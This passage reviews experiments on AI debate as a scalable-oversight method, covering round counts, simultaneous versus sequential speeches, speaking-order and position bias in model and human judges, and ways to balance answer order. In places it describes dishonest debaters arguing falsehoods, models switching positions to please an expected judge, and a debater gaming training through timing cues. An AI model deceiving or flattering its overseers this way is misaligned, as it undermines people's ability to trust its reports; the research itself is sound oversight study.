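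Part of the conflict comes from inferring the incorrect side's persuasiveness from the judge's accuracy. If accuracy stays level in debates between two copies of the same model, so does the incorrect side's win rate, which gives no sign that it is becoming more persuasive. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy did fall, so the incorrect side won more often with that judge. But the incorrect side can win more debates without arguing any better if the judge loses track of a long debate and starts guessing, because accuracy then drifts towards 50%.

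The probabilities also differ from verdicts because the scoring model rated each speech against a stock reply instead of the opponent's real one. And a probability can change without changing the verdict, as when the chance of the correct answer rises from 70% to 85%. The scores are therefore compatible with GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy staying level as rounds are added, and they are evidence against the idea that long debates generally favour the dishonest debater. They are weak evidence about GPT-3.5-Turbo, which may judge the speeches differently.

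In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time. As the rounds went on, the judge agreed less often with both correct and incorrect consultants. Since accuracy improved, its agreement with the incorrect ones must have fallen faster. Khan and colleagues think that asking questions made the judge less deferential. In a debate, the opponent challenges each side from the start, so the judge may be less deferential to begin with.

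All of these debates were about one kind of story. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with no hidden text, and the ninth used questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on the tasks with a hidden text.

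The researchers then cut the debates from three rounds to one, which had no significant effect. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better. The result covers far more kinds of question than the test by Khan and colleagues, but it is imprecise for any single task. With 128 questions and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a gain of three or four points on the logic task, for example.

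Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared two rounds with four on 100 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with the two Claude models running both with and without a calculator, and the judge was the smaller GPT-4o mini. Instead of accuracy, the researchers measured how much better a debater scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. With the scoring rule they used, this agent score difference works out to

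2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᵤ),

where *p*ₜ is the judge's probability for the true answer after a debater has argued for it, and *p*ᵤ is the judge's probability for the untrue answer after a debater has argued for that. A protocol that gives truth no advantage scores 0, and a perfect one scores 2.

In simultaneous debates the difference rose from 1.383 with two rounds to 1.423 with four. In sequential debates it fell from 1.387 to 1.366. The researchers treat both changes as insignificant. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the scores can be converted to the judge's average confidence in the correct answer. That confidence was 84.6% after two rounds and 85.6% after four, compared with 80.9% when the judge saw no debate. The judge could nearly do these problems alone, so debate had little to improve. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly point out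 that, in the 2018 theory, extra turns help with questions that are too hard for a shorter debate, and that school mathematics may not contain such questions. They recommend repeating the test on harder material such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

### One critique or a full debate

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran an experiment with harder tasks and more recent models. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy, the critic, read it and said whether it agreed. In a full debate, the two then exchanged two rounds of speeches before a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In an opening-only debate, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In June 2026, they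 added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

The judge's score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have a misleadingly high plain accuracy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Full debate | Opening-only debate |
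|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
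| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |

The judge scored higher with the full debate than without the later speeches in four rows of the table, and lower in the other four. The largest difference was on mathematics, where Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, scored five points lower with the full debate. On code and logic, debate as a whole helped three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution unopposed. For those three pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

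In this experiment, the critic reads the solution before responding to it, so even the "opening-only" version contains one reply. In a simultaneous debate about a story, by contrast, neither side has seen the other's argument when it writes its opening. The experiment shows that a judge who already has a criticism gains nothing from hearing more about it, not that a judge can do without criticism.

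Elasky and colleagues attribute the result to how judges used the critic. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. On code, for example, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. These judges scored within three points of the critic. Once a judge has adopted the critic's assessment, a later speech can improve the verdict only if the critic is wrong and the proposer can show it.

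The judges in the other two pairs mostly summarised what the critic had said. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases with no critic, 16% after reading a critic's opening, and 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 25% after the opening to 53% after a full debate. These judges checked more when there were extra rounds, but their scores didn't improve. The critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors, so the judges had nothing useful to learn from them.

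More speeches could hurt the judge's performance when only one side spoke. On mathematics, letting the proposer keep defending its solution without a critic lowered macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.535 when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, and the other two judges also did worse. Khan and colleagues had found that consultancy improved with more rounds, but their judge could question the consultant between speeches, so the extra rounds in the two experiments are not equivalent.

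### Why the later speeches add so little

Kenton and colleagues interpret the *QuALITY* results to mean that in debates about stories, the openings may already contain the evidence the judge needs. If a debater can quote the decisive sentence at once, nobody has to expose a flaw in the other side's argument. Other results fit this reading. In 2022, the snippets helped the judges more than the arguments, which didn't help. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotes than when they also saw the arguments.

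Their human judges gave a different account, though. Of the sixteen who answered a survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. People may feel that they need more rounds without becoming more accurate, but the survey is a reason not to assume that human judges would do as well with only the opening statements. The experiments that shortened or extended debates between models all used model judges.

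Accuracy may also stay level because later rounds give the judge more to read but little new evidence. In Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% in debates between people. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the amount of new quotation per round gives about 480 characters from the story in a GPT-4 debate and about 980 in a human one, although the human debates were a round shorter on average. Khan and colleagues also saw repeated quotes, even after best-of-16 selection.

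Weak judges may get worse with more rounds because they lose track, not only because debaters repeat themselves. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy declined, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo's held steady on the same questions. Judges can also fail to use a good rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on a logic task that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. The task gives the judge a list of rules and facts such as "Fae is a cat", and the debaters defend two chains of reasoning, one of which is false because some of its statements have been negated. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed, so another round of pointing it out might not have helped.

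Untrained debaters are also poor at rebuttal, so giving them another round is unlikely to help. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges rated how well each side engaged with its opponent from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6, and human debaters averaged only 2.5. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that their human judges got wrong. The correct side had chosen its quotes badly in 67% of them and had not answered its opponent adequately in 26%.

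Poor debating is a less convincing explanation for the 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much stronger than the debaters of 2023 and 2024, yet rebuttals between them still made no difference on the logic puzzles, where the critic's first response had already given the judge nearly everything the critic knew. A lack of training isn't clearly the cause either, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal judge accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

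The most likely reason extra rounds didn't help therefore depends on the task. In the story debates, the useful quotes tended to come early, and later rounds repeated them. In the code and logic tasks, one critique was enough for judges that could check it. Weak judges explain the drops in accuracy better than they explain the many results that showed no change.

### Which questions might reward a reply

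Extra rounds should matter more when the evidence doesn't fit into an opening speech. The most encouraging evidence for this comes from debates between people. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context and allowed only 250 characters of quotation per speech. The debaters kept bringing in new passages, and what the judges learned per round outweighed what they lost by continuing. We would expect this if later rounds raised accuracy, but it doesn't prove that they did, because nobody ran the same debates at a fixed shorter length.

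A reply should also matter when criticism is easy to make and hard to check. In the programming tasks, a judge could test a critic's counterexample without hearing from the proposer again. But suppose the solution is a plan for a drug trial, and the critic objects that patients who feel worse will drop out and make the drug look better than it is. The proposer might reply that the plan counts every dropout as a failure, and point to the paragraph with that rule. Without this reply, the judge may reject a sound plan. If the plan has no such rule, the proposer's weak reply is evidence for the objection. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help with experimental design and research ideas, but they have not tested it in those areas yet.

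The existing experiments are least like debates in which each reply narrows the dispute, as in the prime-counting debate, where the judge could check a single number but not the total. If such a debate stops after the openings, the judge has two large claims and no way to choose between them. Testing whether more rounds help in these debates would require problems that the judge cannot solve alone, debaters who can find the error, and a last step simple enough for the judge to check. School mathematics didn't meet the first condition, because the judge was already about 81% confident in the correct answers. The logic task in the study by Kenton and colleagues often didn't meet the last, because the judge couldn't recognise the flaw even after the debater had found it.

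## Does it matter whether debaters speak at once or in turn, and who speaks last?

Two experiments compared simultaneous with sequential debates, and neither found a significant difference in how well the honest side did. Speaking order can still matter, because a judge who favours the last speaker helps the honest side when it speaks second and hurts it when it speaks first, and the two effects can cancel out in the average. In two other experiments, a model judge favoured the second speaker and human judges favoured the first, but both experiments had a design weakness that could have produced the result without any real effect of order.

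### What the last word is worth

In a sequential debate, the second speaker gets one extra reply, and nobody can answer claims made in its last speech, such as the invented repair in the cargo-ship debate. The judge also decides with that speech fresh in mind. A rule against new evidence in the closing speech would prevent such late claims, but the judge would still read the second speaker's speech last.

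Speaking first can also help, because the first speaker describes the dispute before anyone else does. In the cargo-ship debate, the stowaway side might open by presenting the engineer as a woman with a secret. The leak side would then have to spend part of its speech countering that impression, leaving fewer words to discuss the gauge.

Simultaneous debate gives both sides the same chances, but the debaters may not address each other's arguments. Suppose the leak side says in round 1 that the gauge reads red. In round 2, the stowaway side explains that the gauge has been stuck since launch. The leak side, writing at the same time, hasn't seen this, so it writes about how dangerous a red reading is. It can't address the faulty gauge until round 3, if there is one.

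There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three language models forecast US inflation over two rounds. In one version, each model saw what the others had already written in the same round, while in another it saw only the previous round. A turn counted as engaging with another model if it named that model and used a word such as "disagree" or "support". Engagement was 3.8 percentage points more common when the models saw same-round messages, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.069). Even this small difference may have arisen because the models had more chances to respond, since four of the six turns had something to respond to with same-round messages and only three did with previous-round messages. The models were also not defending opposite answers, so they had less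 reason to attack each other than debaters do.

Taking turns doesn't guarantee a reply either. The human debaters recruited by Michael and colleagues spoke in turn after their opening statements, but in 21% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. That is only about five debates.

### Average results for the two formats

Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous and turn-based debate in 2024, in the same set of experiments that varied the number of rounds. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and they concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was unimportant.

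This comparison did not use best-of-N, so each debater submitted the first speech it wrote. A debater that could choose the most persuasive of several closing speeches might make better use of the last word, but best-of-4 selection made little difference to accuracy in the study's other tests.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no significant difference between the formats on their school mathematics problems. They measured how much a debater gains by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference. The two formats scored almost the same after two rounds, and simultaneous debates scored 0.057 higher after four, on a scale where a perfect format scores 2. The one extra reply makes up more of a short debate, so if it were distorting the results, we would expect a larger gap after two rounds than after four. The gap was smaller after two rounds, though with 100 questions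 the differences are probably noise.

### A model judge that favoured the second speaker

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, counted how often the second speaker won debates on questions with no correct answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently when they reworded the question.

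GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another in all six pairings. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. In the sequential format, each pair debated each question twice, with a different model opening each time, for a total of 290 debates per pairing. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of those debates, and would win 163 (56%) or more only about one time in 50.

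In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also the most one-sided pairing. In their sequential debates, o3 won 76% of the time, so speaking order may have affected fewer outcomes.

Differences in model strength do not explain the other five results. Each model spoke second in half of its debates with a given opponent, so a stronger model would add as many wins for the first speaker as for the second.

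### How the advantage can hide in an average

At first sight, Carro and colleagues contradict Kenton and colleagues. But one group counted wins for the second speaker, while the other counted correct verdicts. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the honest side speaks second, and *b* its accuracy when the honest side speaks first. If each happens half of the time,

judge accuracy = (*a* + *b*)/2,

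second speaker's win rate = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Accuracy depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, and the second speaker's win rate depends on their difference, so you can't calculate one from the other. The three judges below have the same accuracy.

| Judge | Honest side speaks second | Honest side speaks first | Judge accuracy | Second speaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores order | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% | 50% |
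| Favours the last speaker | 85% correct | 65% correct | 75% | 60% |
| Favours the first speaker | 65% correct | 85% correct | 75% | 40% |

If simultaneous debate also produces 75% accuracy, comparing the two formats shows no difference for any of these judges. Kenton and colleagues randomised whether the first answer was the correct one, so the honest side spoke first in about half of their sequential debates. Their result therefore shows that taking turns did little harm to average accuracy, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for the second speaker.

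The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a judge picks the honest side at odds of 6 to 1 (86% accuracy), and speaking last doubles a debater's odds of winning. The honest side's odds are then 12 to 1 when it speaks second (92%) and 3 to 1 when it speaks first (75%). Averaged over both orders, accuracy is 84%, two points lower than it would be if speaking last gave no advantage, although the second speaker now wins 59% of debates. A two-point drop would probably be too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred questions.

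The agent score difference also misses this bias. If a debater speaks in the same position whether its answer is true or false, a bonus for that position raises both of the probabilities that the score compares, so it largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Taken as probabilities, the percentages in the table above give a debater who speaks first 0.75 − 0.25 with the judge who ignores order and 0.65 − 0.15 with the judge who favours the last speaker. Both differences are 0.5, which gives a score of 1.

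Carro and colleagues' ratings of the debaters also average over speaking order. In Elo points, o3 scored 110.7 in simultaneous debates and 107.6 in sequential ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9 and 6.0. The two weaker models' scores changed more. GPT-4o fell from −35.3 to −59.8 in the sequential format while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from −88.3 to −53.8, so they swapped places at the bottom. From the rankings alone, format seems to have hardly mattered for the stronger models, but the same experiment found a strong preference for the second speaker.

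The average doesn't tell a person how far to trust a single verdict. With the judge who favours the last speaker, the chance of a correct verdict is either 85% or 65%, depending on whether the honest side speaks last, and the person can't tell which without knowing which side is honest. Reversing the order, the test Kovařík and Carey proposed, would expose such a judge. Irving and colleagues reported each order separately in the pixel game, and the experiments with language models could do the same. Even with only 128 questions, a gap as large as 85% against 65% would be about 2.7 standard errors, enough to notice.

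### Was it the order or the side?

The two results are therefore compatible. But speaking second may not have caused the wins that Carro and colleagues counted in 2025, because the second speaker in their sequential debates also never chose its own side.

Before each sequential debate, the researchers asked one model which position it wanted to defend. They also gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own views, which they had already measured. For a model that put duty above revenge, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Models often abandoned their own view for the one they expected the judge to like. The model that chose its position spoke first, and its opponent took the remaining position and spoke second. The prompts in the paper's appendix confirm this order, since "Debater 2" always has the assigned position and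 always receives a transcript containing its opponent's opening.

Carro and colleagues told the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to stay analytical and objective, and never showed it the personality description they had given the debaters. The first speaker may therefore have argued for revenge to suit the vindictive judge in that description rather than the actual one, leaving the more widely acceptable position to the second speaker.

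This could produce a large second-speaker advantage by itself. Suppose the judge ignores the speeches and always picks the more conventional position. If the first speaker chooses the unconventional position in 60% of debates, the second speaker wins 60%, or 174 out of 290. If each debate were a coin toss, a result that far from even would occur less than one time in a thousand.

The judge seemed to firmly favor certain positions. In the simultaneous debates, where both models argued both positions and the researchers swapped the arguments, it chose the same position in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They don't report how often the judge favored the position left to the second speaker, so we can't tell how much of the advantage the judge's preferences explain.

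They argue that the assignment of sides can't explain the imbalance, because each debater argued both positions and opened at least once. That balances the models, but the first speaker can still end up with the same position in both debates. This happens, for example, if both models prefer to argue for revenge. The significance test also treats the 290 debates as independent, although each question appears twice.

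The data from Carro and colleagues may already contain a cleaner test. On some questions, the two models chose opposite positions, so each model defended the same position in both debates and only the speaking order changed. If the second speaker still won more than half of those debates, neither the position nor the model's strength could explain it. Carro and colleagues pooled these debates with the rest.

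There are other reasons the result may not carry over to factual questions. When a question has no correct answer, no quotation or calculation can settle it, so the judge may rely more on who spoke last. Carro and colleagues used a single model as the judge, whereas Kenton and colleagues used several judges of different strengths. Carro and colleagues also paired different models, while most debate experiments use two copies of one model.

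Some independent evidence suggests that model judges favor the closing side. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that language models were more likely to name the side that ended a debate as the winner, and that they tended to prefer whichever side the prompt listed second. Both preferences could come from judges giving more weight to whatever appears later, so the finding doesn't show that the closing side won because its last speech went unanswered. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing judges the same simultaneous speeches in both orders, because neither side gets an extra reply in that format.

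Influenced by the 2025 result, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debate in their 2026 experiments with human judges, to avoid favouring the second speaker. This is a reasonable precaution even if the original estimate is too high, because neither side gets the last word and the debates lose only one chance to reply.

### Human judges who favoured the first speaker

A study of human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Language models debated who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns describing the scene, then making their accusations, then giving rebuttals. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

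The researchers were mainly interested in rhetorical tricks, such as unnecessary jargon, which they added to one side's speeches in most debates. But speaking order was more strongly associated with the verdicts than the tricks were. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the debates without tricks, at 75% against 32%, although only 72 people judged those.

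The rules of these debates may have reduced any advantage of speaking last. Neither side could invent facts, and the rebuttals could not introduce new evidence. In the cargo-ship debate, for example, the leak side could not have finished with a made-up repair. The judges also had not read the story, so they first learned about the crime from the facts the opening speaker chose, which may have shaped how they understood the rest.

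In the debates with tricks, the second speaker may have had another handicap. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal, so when that side spoke first, the second speaker was still replying to the original speeches. This can't explain the whole effect, since the gap was larger in the unaltered debates.

A more serious problem is that each story had only one speaking order. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy of 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% among judges who explained their choice. If the honest side happened to speak first in the easier stories, judges would be more accurate when it spoke first, even if speaking order had no effect on them.

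Liu and colleagues report a very small *p*-value for the effect (below 0.001), but that value depends on counting the 369 judges as independent evidence. Adding judges makes the estimate for each story more precise, but the study still has only four stories. There are six ways to choose which two have the honest side first, so the two easiest stories would both end up in that group by chance one time in six. The study is a good reason to test order effects in people, but a convincing test would run every story in both orders.

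Psychologists who have studied the same question outside AI call an advantage for the side heard first primacy, and an advantage for the side heard last recency. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with the two sides of a court case. They varied the delay between the sides and the delay before people gave their opinion. When the second side immediately followed the first and people gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. When a week separated the sides and people gave their opinion straight after the second, the second side had the advantage. With no delay at either point, order made little difference.

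Miller and Campbell found little effect of order under conditions like those of a judge who reads a whole AI debate in one sitting and decides at once. Delay could matter more in an experiment like Michael and colleagues', where participants could log in and take their turns at different times. The comparison is limited because the 1959 experiment presented each side's case as a single block, so it tested the effects of memory and timing but not the value of an extra reply.

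### When slow writing gives a debater away

If a judge watches a debate as it happens, the time each debater takes can also suggest who has the wrong answer. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debater with the wrong answer was often slower, perhaps because it had to search the story for passages that could be made to fit. They therefore released each round's two speeches together.

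Even a weak timing clue could raise judges' accuracy substantially. Suppose the dishonest debater is slower in 65% of rounds, and delays in different rounds are independent. A judge who reads nothing and picks the debater who was faster in at least two of three rounds would be right about 72% of the time. Human judges in the consultancy sessions were right 74% of the time after reading everything. An experiment that let judges see the timing could report high accuracy even if the arguments contributed very little. If developers used those verdicts to train debaters, a dishonest debater could improve its score just by writing faster.

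The rule works whether the debaters write at the same time or in turn, as in the later rounds of that experiment. The researchers assigned the answers to the two debaters at random, so the honest side spoke last about half the time. Their 84% accuracy is an average over the two orders, as are the figures from Kenton and colleagues.

In debates between models, timing rarely reveals which debater is defending the false answer, because the judge usually receives a finished transcript without timestamps. It could do so if a person watched two models write their speeches live, since a model that reasoned for longer before defending a false answer would start writing later.

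### Panels that vote without a judge

Researchers also use "debate" to mean several models discussing a problem and then voting, and speaking order matters there too. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger model on a panel with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the panel's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

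The researchers measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when answering alone and the panel ended up with one of their two answers. Speaking first was an advantage in this experiment. The stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The panel's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

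This doesn't contradict a second-speaker advantage in judged debate, because panel members are free to change their minds. Only the first speaker on a panel answers before seeing anyone else's view. If the stronger model speaks last, it reads two answers from the weaker model first and may give in to them. In a judged debate, the second speaker has instructions to rebut the opening and never concede, so reading the opponent's speech gives it arguments to attack. The final decision belongs to a judge who has no vote to defend.

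Another result from Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. They told the stronger model to be less agreeable while it still spoke last, which made it behave more like a debater with an assigned side. Its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points, almost half of what it had lost by speaking last, and the panel's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well increased the stronger model's influence further, but the panel was less accurate than when only the stronger model's instructions changed, which suggests that the weaker models had been contributing something useful.

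Even within panels, the order in which models write can have a different effect from the order in which they read. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which panel members wrote their views independently, and the researchers then changed the order in which those views appeared. Views that appeared later had more influence. Because the views were already written, reordering them changed only when the other models read them, whereas a model that speaks first in a live discussion can also change what the others write.

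## How should a study balance the order in which arguments are shown?

If a study only needs an unbiased average, the experimenter can randomly choose which side the judge reads first for each question. Showing every debate in both orders takes twice as many judgements, but it also lets the experimenter measure how much the judge depends on order and see which verdicts change. A sequential debate makes sense only in its original order, so the experimenter has to generate extra debates in which the other side speaks first.

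### How large is position bias?

*Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, studies position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It measures whether a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again, whether it keeps its verdict when the two answers swap places, and whether its verdicts favour one position. A judge that always picks the first answer scores perfectly on the first measure and fails the other two.

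Khan and colleagues measured the bias on the 47 questions from their human trials. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias in every format. People showed little bias when they read a debate, about as much as GPT-4-Turbo, and more when they answered without one. Khan and colleagues had expected GPT-4-Turbo to give a probability near 50% whenever a swap changed its verdict. It was less confident on average in those cases, but in a quarter of them it was still over 98% confident. Discarding the judge's unsure verdicts would therefore not remove all the ones that depend on order.

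Newer judges differ widely in how much they favour one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 models pairs of chatbot replies in both orders and measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first reply was from 50%. If there are no ties, this bias is half the gap between a judge's accuracy in the two orders. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second has a gap of 20 points. It picks the first answer 80% of the time in the first order and 40% in the second, which averages 60%, so its bias is 10 points.

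| Judge | Distance from 50% (points) | Implied gap in accuracy between orders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 38.4 |

Stronger models usually had less bias, but GPT-5.4 had more than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, at 1.3 points.

Swapping the order of two options changes judges' verdicts more often when the options are nearly equal. In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) posted in April, models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed itself in 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

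Even the direction of the bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite bias for the same model when it compared text summaries. Of the 329 pairs on which its verdict depended on order, it chose whichever summary came second in 273 and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more strongly on that task, although it was near the middle of Norman and colleagues' ranking. An experimenter therefore can't correct for a judge's bias by subtracting a figure from a published table.

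Most of these tests involve finished answers, not arguments between opponents. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closer to a debate. Its model judges read arguments from two opposing advocates in 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, and the researchers varied the order of the arguments to test for position bias. Because these cases have no agreed right answer, this test can show that a verdict depends on order, but not whether the order made it less accurate.

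### How an unbalanced design changes the score

Take the judge who is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. With the same arguments, this judge scores 80% if the experimenter always puts the correct answer first, 70% if it comes first on half of the questions, and 60% if it never does. Putting the correct answer first on another 10% of the questions raises the score by 2 points.

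This mistake is easy to make because datasets often store the correct answer in a fixed position. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for judges, put every correct answer first. A program that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%, so they randomised the positions before testing their models. Khan and colleagues' single-order runs also always put the correct answer first, according to Kenton and colleagues, who learned this from Khan's team. This doesn't affect the Khan team's main results with model judges, which average both orders.

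An unbalanced design can also distort the comparison between two formats. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges often showed more position bias in debates than in other formats. Suppose a judge's accuracy after a debate is 80% when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second, and that the judge's accuracy when answering alone is 72% and 68%. Both pairs average 70%, so debate doesn't help this judge. A study that always put the correct answer first would report 80% with debate and 72% without, an eight-point benefit that comes entirely from the order. If the judge favoured the second answer instead, the same order would make debate look harmful.

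### Three ways to balance the order

To swap a transcript, the experimenter generates one debate and shows it to the judge in two versions. In the cargo-ship debate, the first version lists the stowaway as answer A and puts the stowaway side's speech first in each round. The second version lists the gas leak as answer A and puts the leak side's speech first. The rounds stay in the same order. The experimenter then averages the two verdicts. Because both versions contain the same speeches, a difference between the verdicts can't come from better or worse arguments.

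To regenerate, the experimenter runs a second debate with the answers in the opposite seats and has the judge read each debate once. The two debates then differ in their speeches as well as their order, so the verdict may change only because the stowaway side mentions the meal trays in one debate and overlooks them in the other. But averaging over two debates makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky set of speeches.

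To randomise the order, the experimenter tosses a coin for each question, runs one debate and collects one verdict. This doesn't show whether the judge would have decided a particular question differently in the other order, but across many questions the correct answer comes first about half of the time.

| Method | Debates per question | Judgements per question | What differs between a question's two verdicts |
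|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 1 | 2 | Order only |
| Regenerate | 2 | 2 | Order and speeches |
| Randomise | 1 | 1 | There is only one verdict |

When people are the judges, swapping means showing the two versions to different judges, since reading one version could influence how someone judges the other. In 2026, Carro and colleagues turned 100 pairs of claims into 200 debates by swapping the speeches, and each human participant judged only one debate. Khan and colleagues instead randomised the answer order in each transcript that a person judged.

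An experimenter can also reverse the order partway through. When Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss a debate, they showed the panel members' first-round messages in one order and their second-round messages in reverse, which gave every member the same average place. In a two-round debate with two sides, this would put one side first in round 1 and last in round 2. Both sides would have the same average place, but that side would have both the opening and the closing speech. A judge who gives extra weight to the beginning and the end would still favour it, so the experimenter would also need to balance which side gets those two speeches across questions.

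### What makes a transcript safe to swap

Swapping works only in simultaneous debates, where neither speech in a round replies to the other. Even there, the speeches can refer to the original layout. Suppose the leak side writes, "Debater A ignores the red gauge." After the swap, the leak side is Debater A, so it appears to be criticizing itself. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues left the letters A and B and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts. They point out that names such as Alice and Bob also introduce "he" and "she", which a program would have to correct throughout the transcript. For the same reason, the speeches should avoid phrases such as "the argument above".

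The judge's prompt must include the labels that the debaters' prompts leave out. Khan and colleagues told the judge which debater was defending which answer, and Debater A's speech always came first. In the interactive version, human judges often addressed a debater by name or letter, and the next speeches answered those comments. This made an exact swap impractical, so the researchers ran these debates separately in both positions.

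### Is randomising enough?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of ordering the answers. One showed each question in a single order, with the correct answer placed at random, and the other used both orders, with a new debate generated for each. Using both orders reduced the variance slightly but did not significantly change mean accuracy. The judges' average preference for the first or second answer also stayed the same, because using both orders doesn't make a judge less biased. They concluded that randomising the position is sufficient, without evaluating every question in both orders.

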